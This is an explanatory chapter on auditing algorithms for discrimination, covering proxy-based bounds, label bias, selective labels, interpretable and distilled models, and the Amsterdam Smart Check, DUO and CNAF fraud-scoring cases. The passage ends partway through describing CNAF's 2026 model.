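Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, studied an auditor who has decisions in one data set and race in another, linked only by proxies. They proved that the auditor can't determine the exact gap between racial groups, however large the data sets are, unless the proxies perfectly predict either race or the decision, or the auditor adds assumptions. They recommend calculating every value of the gap that is consistent with the data.

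If a share p of a neighbourhood's applicants belong to A, and the lender approves a share q of all its applicants, then the share who are both in A and approved must lie between these limits:

max(0, p + q − 1) and min(p, q)

In North, p is 0.80 and q is 0.74, so between 540 and 740 of the approved applicants belong to A. In South, p is 0.20 and q is 0.33, so the number is between 0 and 200. The lender therefore approved between 540 and 940 of A's 1,000 applicants. It approved 1,070 people in total, so the figure for B falls from 530 to 130 as the figure for A rises. The gap in approval rates is between 1 and 81 percentage points, so the auditor can be sure that B did worse but can't tell whether the difference is very small or very large.

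Ranges calculated from real data can be just as wide. Kallus and colleagues used county, income and both together as proxies for race in a sample of 14,903 mortgage applications. Every range contained both the true gap and zero. They could narrow the range based on income by assuming that the relationship between race and approval changes only gradually as income rises, but the size of the gap between White and Black applicants remained very uncertain.

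Better proxies helped in a medical example. Kallus and colleagues used records of 4,891 patients to fit a model that recommends a high or low dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. They used gene variants as proxies for race because they correlate with race and help predict the right dose. The resulting range was narrow enough to show that, among patients who needed a high dose, the model recommended one less often to Asian patients than to others.

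A range of 1 to 81 points hardly helps a regulator set compensation, but it is less misleading than a single figure of 41 or 24.6 points reported with no warning about how the auditor calculated it.

### When the recorded outcome is the wrong one

An auditor who knows everyone's race can still be misled by the label, which is the outcome that developers train a model to predict. Label bias occurs when the label differs from the outcome that matters for the decision, and differs more for one group than for another.

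In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) documented this in software that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. They obtained the algorithm's inputs, its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, and the patients' later costs and health records. The hospital automatically selected patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

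The model used one year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict a patient's total medical costs the next year. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to have medical costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. An auditor who checked calibration against cost would have passed the model.

But the programme was for people with complex health needs. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, and White patients had 3.8. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and childcare, unequal treatment by doctors, and mistrust. A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

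To test the effect of the label, the researchers trained new models on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The health model predicted cost less accurately. Its top 3% of patients accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for the cost model.

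The larger change often quoted from this study, from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation, not a retrained model. In the simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill.

Chronic conditions are not a perfect label either. A doctor has to diagnose them, so a group that sees doctors less often will have more undiagnosed conditions. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings, which depend less on a doctor's judgement, also showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

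### When only some outcomes are visible

The hospital could observe costs and illness even for patients it had not selected, but a lender cannot observe whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose 90% of the invented lender's borrowers repay in each group, which is 621 of the 690 in A and 342 of the 380 in B. The positive predictive values are then equal. The false negative rate, here the share of creditworthy applicants whom the lender refuses, is unknown for both groups because there is no record of whether refused applicants would have repaid. If none of B's 620 refused applicants would have repaid, B's rate is zero, and if all of them would have, it is 620 out of 962, or 64%. The same reasoning gives a range from zero to 33% for A. The lender might be turning away creditworthy applicants from B far more often than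 those from A, or the reverse.

Lenders often estimate the missing outcomes by reject inference. They fit a model of repayment to the approved applicants and apply it to the refused ones. This assumes that approved and refused applicants with the same recorded facts would repay equally often. The assumption fails if loan officers noticed something relevant that they didn't write down. It also can't be checked for types of applicant the lender never approves.

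A more reliable method is to lend to a random sample of people whom the lender would normally refuse, though the lender has to accept the losses. If it lent to 62 of B's 620 refused applicants and 31 repaid, it could estimate that about 310 of the 620 would have repaid, which gives a false negative rate of about 48%. The sample is small, so the repayment rate of 50% could be off by about 12 percentage points in either direction.

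Some lenders could instead compare strict and lenient loan officers. If applications reach officers at random, lenient officers will approve some applicants like those whom strict officers refuse, and the lender can see whether they repay. This works best if the officers rank applicants in roughly the same order, and the lender still can't learn about people whom every officer refuses. An auditor might also use credit bureau records to see whether refused applicants repaid loans from other companies. This method assumes that the other loans had similar terms and that people who found another lender resemble those who didn't.

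### How lenders test their own models

US lenders have dealt with missing race data for decades because fair lending law has long prohibited discrimination. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how this works in practice. Every interviewee at a regulated institution described a unit responsible for fair lending.

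Such a unit typically starts by reviewing the model's inputs. Some institutions sort inputs into red (forbidden), yellow (needing further analysis) and green (clearly connected to credit) lists. The unit then usually tests models that approve or price loans for disparate impact. Lenders use impact ratios, standardised mean differences (the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation) and marginal effects, which estimate how much the chance of approval changes with group membership. They commonly use BISG to estimate race but have no comparable method for most other protected attributes, and one engineer said that testing mostly covered race and sex.

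One lender compares each group's predicted default rate with its historical rate, and treats the model as low risk if the predictions don't widen the gap between groups. The historical rates may reflect unequal treatment, so this check has the same weakness as testing the hospital's algorithm against cost.

#### Searching for a less discriminatory model

When a model fails, many lenders look for a less discriminatory alternative, a model that performs about as well with a smaller gap. Most use drop-one analysis, removing one input, retraining the model and checking the gap again. This often achieves little with a complex model, because the remaining inputs can contain much of the same information. A few lenders build thousands of candidate models with different inputs and settings, and choose the fairest whose performance is within 1% or 2% of the original's.

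Lenders avoid more direct methods largely because they fear that using race to adjust a model would count as disparate treatment. Many also keep demographic data from the people who build models. Some modellers were told only that their model had failed, and had to change it without seeing the test results. One lender gave its modellers a tool that estimates bias, but limited how often they could run it so that they couldn't infer applicants' race from its results.

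There is no agreed limit on how much performance a lender should give up for a smaller gap, and business executives usually have the final say. Some companies accept no loss. One vendor described modellers who would reject an alternative that scored 0.49 instead of 0.50 on a measure of how well a model separates defaulters from other borrowers. The same vendor said companies may let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it, which makes it hard to defend refusing small losses for the sake of fairness.

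#### The role of supervisors

The EEOC mostly acts on complaints, but financial supervisors can examine a bank without suspecting it of wrongdoing. The people interviewed considered these examinations a stronger motive for testing than private lawsuits. One lawyer said their institution documented its searches for alternatives mainly to avoid an unpleasant examination.

Supervisors gave little guidance on which tests to run or what results to accept. Some lenders used this freedom to try better methods. Others did just enough to satisfy an examiner, and one often skipped statistical tests for models that used ordinary credit data. Actual practice may be worse than the interviews suggest, since people have reason to present their own compliance work favourably. Black and colleagues didn't interview anyone from smaller institutions or state regulators.

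The CFPB has since announced that it would stop bias reviews based solely on statistical evidence, and then removed disparate impact from Regulation B. Courts have consistently held that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself covers disparate impact, so borrowers may still be able to sue. But if lenders kept testing because of examinations, many will probably now test less.

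## What can be read directly from an interpretable model?

An auditor can read an interpretable model to see how it uses race, sex or age, even without knowing the applicants' race. This works best as a check for disparate treatment. Disparate impact also depends on who applies and how they later perform, which the model's formula doesn't include.

### Scorecards, rule lists and additive models

A scorecard adds up a few whole-number points. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) reproduces one that predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of release. It adds up to two points for the number of prior arrests, one for prior arrests under a local ordinance and one for being aged 18 to 24, and subtracts one for being 40 or over. The predicted risk is 26.9% for a total of 0, 50% for a total of 1 and 73.1% for a total of 2.

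An auditor can see that this score uses age as an input, but not race or sex. For people with one point for their arrest records, the predicted risk is 27% at age 45, 50% at age 30 and 73% at age 22. Dutch and French agencies have used similarly transparent scores to choose whom to investigate.

A rule list is a chain of if-then rules in which the first rule that fits a person settles the case. Rudin's example, which an algorithm called CORELS built from Florida records, predicts arrest within two years for three kinds of people:

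- men aged 18 to 20
- anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

The list predicts arrest for the people it flags and no arrest for everyone else. An auditor can see without any data that it treats the sexes differently, because it flags a 19-year-old man with no prior offences but not a 19-year-old woman with three.

CORELS searches for the rule list that minimises the share of training cases it gets wrong plus a penalty, λ, for each rule. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to correct at least 1% of all training cases to be included. A rule that helps only a group making up 0.5% of the data can never meet that threshold, however badly the model predicts for that group.

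An additive model allows each input its own curve and adds up the results:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_D(x_D)

Here β₀ is a constant and each f is the curve for one input. In an explainable boosting machine (EBM), each curve is the sum of many small decision trees that use only that input. Training goes through the inputs in turn. An auditor can plot the curve for race and read off the difference between two groups.

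The curves can also expose faults in the data. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) fitted an EBM to intensive-care records and found that the predicted risk of death dropped sharply when a measure of lung function was exactly 332. Hospitals usually don't take this measurement for healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data had filled the gaps with the average, 332. Predicted risk also dipped near blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225, probably because doctors treat patients more aggressively above those thresholds. Someone who read that curve as causal would conclude that slightly higher blood pressure protects patients.

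### The lender's formula with and without the group

Suppose the auditor obtains the invented lender's model, and it sets each applicant's chance of approval like this:

approval = 0.2 + 0.7 × steady job − 0.1 × group B

Each input is 1 if the description fits the applicant and 0 if it doesn't. The formula reproduces all four approval rates in the lender's table, from 90% for A's applicants with a steady record to 10% for B's applicants without one. The last coefficient is the direct penalty for belonging to B, 10 percentage points. The other 21 points of the 31-point gap come from the job record, because the share of applicants with a steady record is 30 points lower in B and 0.7 × 30 = 21.

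The penalty is exact because the lender uses this formula to make its decisions. If an auditor had fitted the same formula to the decisions of human loan officers, the −0.1 would only summarise those decisions, and a difference in existing debt might explain it.

Now suppose the lender removes the group variable and refits the model to the same 2,000 decisions:

approval = 0.13 + 0.73 × steady job

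This blind model gives everyone with a steady record an 86% chance of approval and everyone else a 13% chance. It has no group term, but it still produces a 22-point gap in approval between the groups, because a steady record raises the chance of approval by 73 points and the groups' shares with a steady record differ by 30 points (0.73 × 30 ≈ 22).

The job coefficient rises from 0.70 to 0.73 because the job record is a proxy for the group. B accounts for 36% of the applicants with a steady record and 67% of those without one. The old 10-point penalty on B therefore lowered the approval rate by 3 points more among applicants without a steady record (0.1 × (0.67 − 0.36)), and the job coefficient in the refitted model includes this difference. Members of A without a steady record now bear part of the penalty that used to fall on B, and their chance of approval falls from 20% to 13%.

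An auditor can't discover any of this from the blind formula alone. To calculate the gap, the auditor needs to know what share of each group has a steady record. If 70% of both groups had one, the same formula would produce no gap, and if 90% of A and 10% of B had one, it would produce a gap of 58 points. The auditor also needs repayment records to tell how much of the 0.73 reflects ability to repay and how much is left over from the old penalty.

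The legal scholar Talia Gillis uses the term "input fallacy" for the belief that lenders can prevent discrimination by controlling a model's inputs. She argues for testing the model's results instead. The red, yellow and green lists that some lenders use to screen inputs are open to this objection.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues add in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) that removing race from a model's inputs can hurt the group it is meant to protect. If teachers write weaker recommendation letters for Black students than they deserve, only a model that receives race can learn that these students earn better college grades than their letters suggest.

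### Choosing what to control for

Auditors who have records of decisions but no model often use regression to fit their own formula like the lender's. The inputs other than the protected attribute are the regression's controls. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018) explain in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* that the choice of controls can completely change the answer.

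Omitted-variable bias occurs when the auditor leaves out a relevant factor that differs between the groups, as existing debt might in the lender example. Included-variable bias occurs when the auditor controls for something that the decision-maker had no good reason to use. In *Griggs*, controlling for high-school diplomas would have shrunk the racial gap in the regression, but the plaintiffs were challenging the diploma requirement itself.

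For the original lender, the gap is 31 points with no controls and 10 points with a control for the job record. For the blind lender, the same control reduces the gap from 22 points to zero. Zero is correct for disparate treatment, since the blind model treats any two people with the same record alike. For disparate impact, the control assumes that using the record is justified, which the lender has yet to show.

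Jung and colleagues propose replacing the usual controls with a single one, each person's estimated risk. The auditor first uses all the available information, including race, to estimate the outcome the decision-maker legitimately cares about. The auditor then compares how often people of different races with the same estimated risk get each decision. Finally, the auditor checks how far an unrecorded factor could change the result.

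This method can give either answer for the blind lender, even if the lender's formula stays the same. If applicants repay equally often with or without a steady record, they all have the same risk and the 22-point gap remains. If the record captures every difference in repayment, the lender treats applicants with the same risk alike and the adjusted gap is zero.

Jung and colleagues tried the method on 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City from 2008 to 2011. Officers were supposed to frisk people who might be carrying a weapon. Among the pedestrians they stopped, they frisked 44% of those who were White, 57% of those who were Black and 58% of those who were Hispanic. The table compares the odds of a frisk, meaning the chance of being frisked divided by the chance of not being frisked.

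| Controls | Odds for Black and Hispanic pedestrians relative to White |
|---|---|
| None | about 1.7 |
| Everything recorded before the frisk | about 1.2 |
| Estimated risk of carrying a weapon | about 2 |

Controlling for every variable hides much of the disparity because the police forms include reasons such as "furtive movements", which correlate with race but hardly predict weapons. Controlling for risk makes the disparity larger than the raw figure because stopped White pedestrians were more likely to be armed (an estimated 2.7%, compared with 1.5% of Black and 1.7% of Hispanic pedestrians).

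The researchers also simulated officers who ignored race by design. These officers acted on signs that had little to do with weapons, so the true risk-adjusted odds ratios were 1.6 for Black and 1.7 for Hispanic pedestrians. A regression with every control found almost no disparity. That result was correct as a test for disparate treatment, but an auditor who used it to test for disparate impact would have cleared a policy that burdened minorities without good reason.

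The method requires a clear, measurable goal, which a frisk has and many hiring decisions don't. It also has a selective labels problem, since the police only learned whether someone was armed if they frisked them. The disparities in the real data persisted when Jung and colleagues allowed for an unrecorded factor that tripled the odds of both being frisked and having a weapon found.

### The case for interpretable models

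Rudin argues that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes, which are models too complicated or secret for anyone to follow. An explanation that matched a black box in every case could replace it, so any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong in some cases. With an interpretable model, an auditor can read the calculation directly.

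Rudin also argues that a judge who can see that a score leaves out the seriousness of the current charge can consider it separately, and that short models leave less room for clerical mistakes. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with 5% of forms with five entries. Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs as well, or at least requiring companies to report how accurate an interpretable model would be.

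Rudin considers it largely a myth that simple models predict less well on data with meaningful inputs, and the comparison by Chang and colleagues mostly supports this view. They used AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Across ten data sets, EBMs averaged 86.6%, the same as boosted trees that could combine inputs and slightly better than random forests, another complex method, at 85.5%. On one set of intensive-care records, however, the random forest scored 86.0% and the EBM 83.4%. All ten data sets were tables with separate columns, like the fields on a loan application, so the comparison provides little evidence about models that process free text or images.

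In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, the legal scholars Babic and Cohen (2023) accept that an interpretable model will sometimes be less accurate, especially in medicine. They would still rather have regulators confront that trade-off than rely on explanations produced after the fact, which may not reflect the real reasons for a decision.

Kleinberg and colleagues are also optimistic about auditing models, because auditors can run a model with altered inputs, an experiment that is impossible with a human recruiter. They argue that no one can work out what a program will do in general just by reading its code, so auditors have to test it this way.

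They also want auditors to examine how the developers built the model. The developers choose the outcome to predict, the inputs to collect and the training procedure, and each choice can introduce discrimination that isn't visible in the finished formula. An employer might record each applicant's high school but not their grades. The model then can't recognise students who did well at poorly funded schools, which minority students in the United States are more likely to attend. An auditor with the training data can also retrain the model. If the retrained model is much more accurate than the company's, the developers may have left theirs inaccurate in a way that hurts one group.

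All this depends on companies keeping the data and handing them over, which Kleinberg and colleagues think the law should require.

### How a simple model can be unfair

Simple models may harm the people auditors are trying to protect. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) study models that put different applicants into one cell and give them all the cell's average score. They assume that two applicants with the same full set of facts are equally good regardless of group, and that better sets of facts are relatively more common in the advantaged group.

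Suppose the lender ranks applicants by job record alone, but savings also affect repayment. These are the applicants with a steady record:

| | Group A | Group B | Share who would repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| With savings | 560 | 200 | 95% |
| Without savings | 140 | 200 | 70% |

The model puts all 1,100 applicants in one cell and predicts that 87% would repay. If the lender can afford 550 loans, it has to choose among the applicants at random, and on average 200 loans go to B.

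The main step of the proof splits the cell by ranking B's 200 applicants with savings first, then choosing the other 350 borrowers at random from the remaining 900 people. B now gets about 278 loans instead of 200, and the expected repayment rate rises from 87% to 89%. The new ranking never does worse on either measure, however many loans are available.

Such a split is always possible if a cell contains both groups and applicants of different quality. A simple model fixes some facts, such as the job record, and leaves the others open, so the cell includes members of B with every combination of the open facts. The best of them must be above the cell's average, and moving them to the front improves both accuracy and B's share. If the model also uses group membership, a cell may contain only one group, so Kleinberg and Mullainathan use other moves, such as separating out weaker applicants from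 A. They show that some such move always exists, so every simple model of this kind can be improved on both measures at once.

In their second result, a lender that knows about both jobs and savings gains nothing from knowing an applicant's group. Without the savings data, however, applicants with a steady record have a 90% chance of repaying if they are from A and 82.5% if they are from B, so a lender that wants to maximise repayment has a reason to find out who belongs to B and rank them lower. Kleinberg and Mullainathan see a parallel in a field experiment by Agan and Starr, in which racial gaps in employers' callbacks widened after laws stopped employers from asking about criminal records.

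However, the improved ranking would probably count legally as disparate treatment if the groups were races, because it puts B's applicants ahead of A's applicants with the same job record and savings. The lender could instead use savings for everyone, but this would make B worse off. The first 760 loans would go to the 760 people with both a steady record and savings, of whom 200 are from B. Under the simple model, B would get about 276 of the first 760 loans. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that replacing a simple blind model with a complex blind one will help the disadvantaged group. It also doesn't give the size of the available improvement.

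### Equally accurate models that disagree

Several models can fit the same data equally well and lead to different conclusions about discrimination. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, explain why this happens when inputs are correlated. If some function h₁ of the first input is close to a function h₂ of the second, then:

f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) ≈ [f₁(x₁) + h₁(x₁)] + [f₂(x₂) − h₂(x₂)]

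Both versions make nearly the same predictions, but their curves differ. If x₁ is race and x₂ is neighbourhood, one version may have a large race effect and the other none.

Chang and colleagues found such disagreement in records of 6,172 defendants from Broward County, Florida, where courts used COMPAS. Their best additive models all had AUCs between 74.2% and 74.5%, but some had a strong race effect and one had almost none. That model was a variant of the EBM that picks the most informative input at each step instead of taking the inputs in turn, so strong inputs that correlate with race can absorb the effect of race. An auditor who saw only this variant might conclude that the data contained no racial bias.

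The variant also made larger errors for some small groups. On US census data, its error in predicting who earned more than $50,000 was 5% higher than the standard EBM's overall, but 19% higher for the 271 people whose race was recorded as "other". Removing race from the standard EBM raised the error by only 0.15% overall, but by 5.6% for the 311 Native Americans in the data. The differences for small racial groups in the Florida data are less reliable, since only 31 defendants were Asian and 11 were Native American.

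This ambiguity matters more for claims about the data than for claims about a particular lender's model. If a lender's formula subtracts 10 points for group B, it does so even if another formula would fit equally well. But a developer can choose the version in which race has no visible effect, with almost no loss of accuracy. Auditors should therefore ask which other models the developer considered. Zhang and colleagues recommend giving experts a set of equally good models to compare instead of just one.

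### Copying a black box into a readable model

If a model is secret, an auditor can try to copy it by training an interpretable model to reproduce its scores, a method called distillation. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) presents a version for auditors who can't query the secret model but have records of people's characteristics, scores and outcomes.

The auditor trains two additive models on the same records. The mimic model predicts the black box's score, and the outcome model predicts the actual outcome, such as whether a borrower defaulted. The auditor then subtracts one model's curves from the other's. If the mimic model adds more risk for group B than the outcome model does, the black box may be overstating B's risk. Before training, the auditor may have to rescale the scores so that they rise in line with the actual outcomes. Confidence intervals help separate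 real differences from noise.

Tan and colleagues checked the method on two scores whose inputs they knew. The first was a simple formula for weapon possession, which gives three points for a suspicious object, one for the sight or sound of criminal activity and one for a bulge in clothing. They applied the formula to 126,457 police stops with 40 recorded inputs. The mimic recovered these weights and gave zero weight to every other input. The second was a Chicago police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting. The police had released 16 inputs and said they used only eight. The mimic gave no importance to the other eight, which included race and sex, although those inputs did help the outcome model predict shootings.

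Both checks used data that contained the black box's inputs. A copy can be badly misleading when an important input is missing. Suppose an auditor copies the lender's blind model but has no job records. The copy can use only the group, so it will subtract 22 points for belonging to B, even though the lender's model never receives the group. Rudin makes the same criticism of the news organisation ProPublica, whose linear model of COMPAS scores depended on race. COMPAS itself may depend on race only through correlated inputs such as age and criminal history.

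Tan and colleagues offer a partial check for missing inputs. If a missing input affects both the score and the real outcome, the mimic and the outcome model should tend to make large errors on the same people. The auditor can test for this correlation, and in ProPublica's data the test indicated that important inputs were probably missing. The test can't identify the missing input, and it won't detect one that affects the score but is unrelated to the outcome.

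### When only some people get the readable model

Some developers combine the two kinds of model in a hybrid, which applies a short rule list to the cases it covers and sends the rest to a black box. Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, describe one that predicts reoffending. Its rules cover people aged 30 or over with few or no prior crimes, and people aged 24 to 30 with more than five. A random forest decides all other cases, including everyone under 24, so these people and their lawyers cannot read how the model reached its decision.

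The researchers measure this inequality by calculating the share of each group that the rules cover, then subtracting the lowest share from the highest. If the invented lender used a rule to approve everyone with a steady job record and sent all other applicants to a black box, the rule would cover 70% of A and 40% of B, a difference of 30 percentage points.

Researchers trained thousands of hybrid models with four methods on three data sets, and compared the share of people the rules covered across groups defined by age, sex and race. In several cases the difference approached 100 percentage points, meaning the rules covered nearly all of one group and almost none of another. Differences were usually largest when the rules covered between a quarter and three quarters of all people. With one of the methods, the rules generally covered a smaller share of African American defendants in the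 COMPAS data than of other defendants. An auditor who read only those rules would learn less about how the model treats African American defendants, the group most likely to complain of discrimination.

Developers can fix much of this. Jabbar Zare and colleagues made two of the methods reject any rule list with a difference of more than 5 points in the training data. The differences on new data shrank considerably, and accuracy barely changed. Equally accurate hybrids also often disagree about which individuals get the readable rules, and the restriction did little to change that.

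## Were transparent scoring systems easier to audit in practice?

Amsterdam's welfare department, the Dutch student finance agency DUO and the French family benefits agency CNAF have all scored people with models simple enough to read. By reading them, auditors learned which inputs mattered and ruled out direct use of ethnic origin. But in each case, the gaps between groups became visible only when someone counted the people affected. Establishing whether those people warranted a check was even harder.

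### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation. Investigators could demand bank statements from flagged applicants, summon them or visit their homes, but a flag did not mean rejection. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find more invalid applications among those it did investigate, and avoid bias. It gave its code and documents to journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that the city also ran the journalists' tests on applicants' records and sent back the totals.

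The model was an explainable boosting machine, an additive model whose curves an auditor can plot. It had 15 inputs and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. None of the inputs was a protected attribute, so an auditor looking for disparate treatment would have found nothing obvious, although the designers knew that some inputs might be proxies.

The training data were more worrying. The city used past investigations, in which caseworkers had labelled more than half the applicants "investigation worthy", although they normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that the labels were partly subjective, so if caseworkers had been quicker to suspect foreigners, the model could have learned the same bias.

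Before using the model on live applications, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the people it flagged, with no consequences for them. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first model:

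| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows favour Dutch applicants, and the last favours non-Dutch applicants. The city chose to equalise the second row so that each group would bear the same burden of needless investigations.

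The figures also imply that caseworkers labelled 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data as deserving investigation, compared with 47% of the Dutch. By Chouldechova's identity, that difference alone would make the false positive rate in the third row 1.67 times as high for non-Dutch applicants, and the actual ratio is 1.70. How to interpret this gap therefore depends heavily on whether the labels were right, which an auditor can't learn from the model's curves.

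#### Reweighting and the pilot

Amsterdam tried to remove the bias by reweighting, which gives some training cases more influence than others. Among applicants labelled as worth investigating, the city raised the weight of those with a Western nationality and lowered the weight of those without one. It did the reverse among applicants who were not labelled as worth investigating. The gap in wrongful flags by nationality almost disappeared. The city wrote in its public register of algorithms that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

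Other gaps grew, including the difference in the last row of the table, as expected when the groups' base rates differ. The gap between full-time parents and everyone else, which the city had not tried to correct, also grew.

From June to August 2023, the city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications. The bias was now reversed, with Dutch applicants more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants, and women 22% more likely than men. The model also led to more investigations, not fewer, and they were barely more likely than before to find a problem. In late November 2023, the city announced that it would shelve the project.

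Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra flags to a threshold that was too low for real applicants, a much smaller share of whom deserved investigation than of those in the training data. The city could easily have raised the threshold. Nobody seems to have established why the bias reversed. Reading the reweighted model's curves before the pilot would not have warned an auditor of the reversal, because the model stayed the same and only the applicants changed.

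The journalists' audit depended more on the city's cooperation than on the type of model. They could have compared error rates for a black box in the same way. They also had to trust totals they couldn't check against individual records, and the city failed to exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

### DUO's risk profile

DUO pays a grant to students who live away from their parents, and it used a risk profile to help choose whose homes to visit for signs of misuse. The profile produced a score from 0 to 180 based on three criteria. Students scored higher if they were in vocational education, were younger or lived close to their parents. Staff then went down the list for each region and chose students to check.

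Anyone who read this profile could see that it used age directly. The effect on students with a migration background was harder to see, because DUO did not record their origin. By 2010 it was known that staff mainly selected vocational students with "a non-Dutch-sounding last name", according to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*, but no one re-examined the profile.

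In 2023, lawyers told journalists that 367 of the 376 students they had defended against accusations of misuse had a migration background, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Students with migrant background particularly affected in alleged DUO fraud cases*. The figure suggested a serious problem but did not identify its source, since a case reached court only after a score, a staff decision, a home visit and a dispute. The consultancy PwC then tried to use migration statistics for postcodes, but could not say with certainty whether DUO had treated similar students alike.

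The effect became measurable in May 2024, when the national statistics office, CBS, supplied data on the origins of students at each stage of the process. CBS released only totals for groups of more than ten people, so the data did not reveal any individual student's origin. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) analysed these totals. The table covers the 248,650 students who received the grant in February 2014.

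| Stage | Share with a non-European migration background |
|---|---|
| All recipients | 22.0% |
| Scored as high risk | 36.0% |
| Selected for a check | 63.2% |
| Visited, no misuse found | 45.5% |
| Visited, misuse found | 86.3% |

Students with a non-European background were 2.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to be scored as high risk, 6.2 times as likely to be selected for a check, and 3.0 times as likely to receive a visit that found no misuse.

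With these statistics, Algorithm Audit could test whether each criterion was a proxy for non-European background. In the two lowest levels of vocational education, 63% of students had a non-European background, compared with 13% at universities. Students who lived near their parents were also more likely to have a non-European background, as were older students. But the profile gave older students lower scores, which partly offset the effect of the other two criteria. An auditor might have guessed some of this from the profile alone, but not the combined effect of the three criteria.

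The overall disparity also changed over time. In 2019, students with a non-European background were 0.9 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to be scored as high risk. This was partly because DUO had no parental address for many students born outside Europe and put them in a separate "unknown" category. Children of non-European migrants were still over-represented among students with high scores. Most grant recipients in 2019 were vocational students, because new university students had lost the grant in 2015.

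#### What happened after the score

Much of the disparity arose after the profile had scored students, when staff selected among them. Among students scored as high risk in 2014, staff were 5.5 times as likely to select those with a non-European background as those of Dutch origin. Even in 2019, when the scores showed little overall disparity, staff were 3.6 times as likely to select these students. An auditor who examined only the profile would have missed the disparity in staff selection.

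Algorithm Audit found no evidence that individual officials were prejudiced. It suggested that work instructions may have contributed, for example by excluding student houses from home visits, but it did not investigate the cause.

The results of the visits also do not settle whether the selections were justified. Based on the published totals, about 60% of visits to students with a non-European background ended in a finding of misuse, compared with about one in six visits to everyone else. This difference does not show that staff were choosing the right people, because the visited students were not a random sample of either group, and DUO's random samples were too small to compare misuse rates. The findings were also doubtful, since DUO was losing one in four of its court cases.

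#### The official response

The education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, withdrew the profile soon after the 2023 reports, and DUO switched to random checks. On March 1, 2024, he and DUO's director-general apologised for indirect discrimination. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reported that, after the CBS figures arrived, he told parliament the bias seemed "even more pronounced than we thought". The Dutch data protection authority opened its own investigation. Privacy Web's *DUO discrimineerde met risicoscore fraudeaanpak* reports the conclusion that DUO had no objective justification for the distinctions it made, although it had never registered students' migration background.

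Few auditors can ask a national statistics office for help. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) tests a partial substitute, a program that groups similar students and looks for the group the profile treats worst. The program picked out a cluster with many vocational students, many who lived near their parents, and many aged 15 to 18 or 25 to 50. This broadly matched the students who were affected according to the CBS data. But without those data, an auditor would not have known how many people in the cluster had a migration background.

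### CNAF's score

CNAF oversees payments to 13.8 million French households a month and uses a model to score each household's risk of having been overpaid. It gave the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net part of the code for older versions of the model, and the group published the weights. CNAF refused to release the version then in use.

In October 2024, La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to end the CNAF's scoring. The coalition's statement, *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (Syndicat des avocats de France, 2026), lists low income, unemployment, income support and disability benefit among the factors that raised a score.

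CNAF introduced a new model in January 2026 and published its code and weights. CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) describes it as a logistic regression that predicts overpayments of at least €600 lasting at least six months. The model multiplies a starting figure by an odds ratio for each fact about the household:

odds of overpayment = base odds × OR₁ × OR₂ × OR₃ × …

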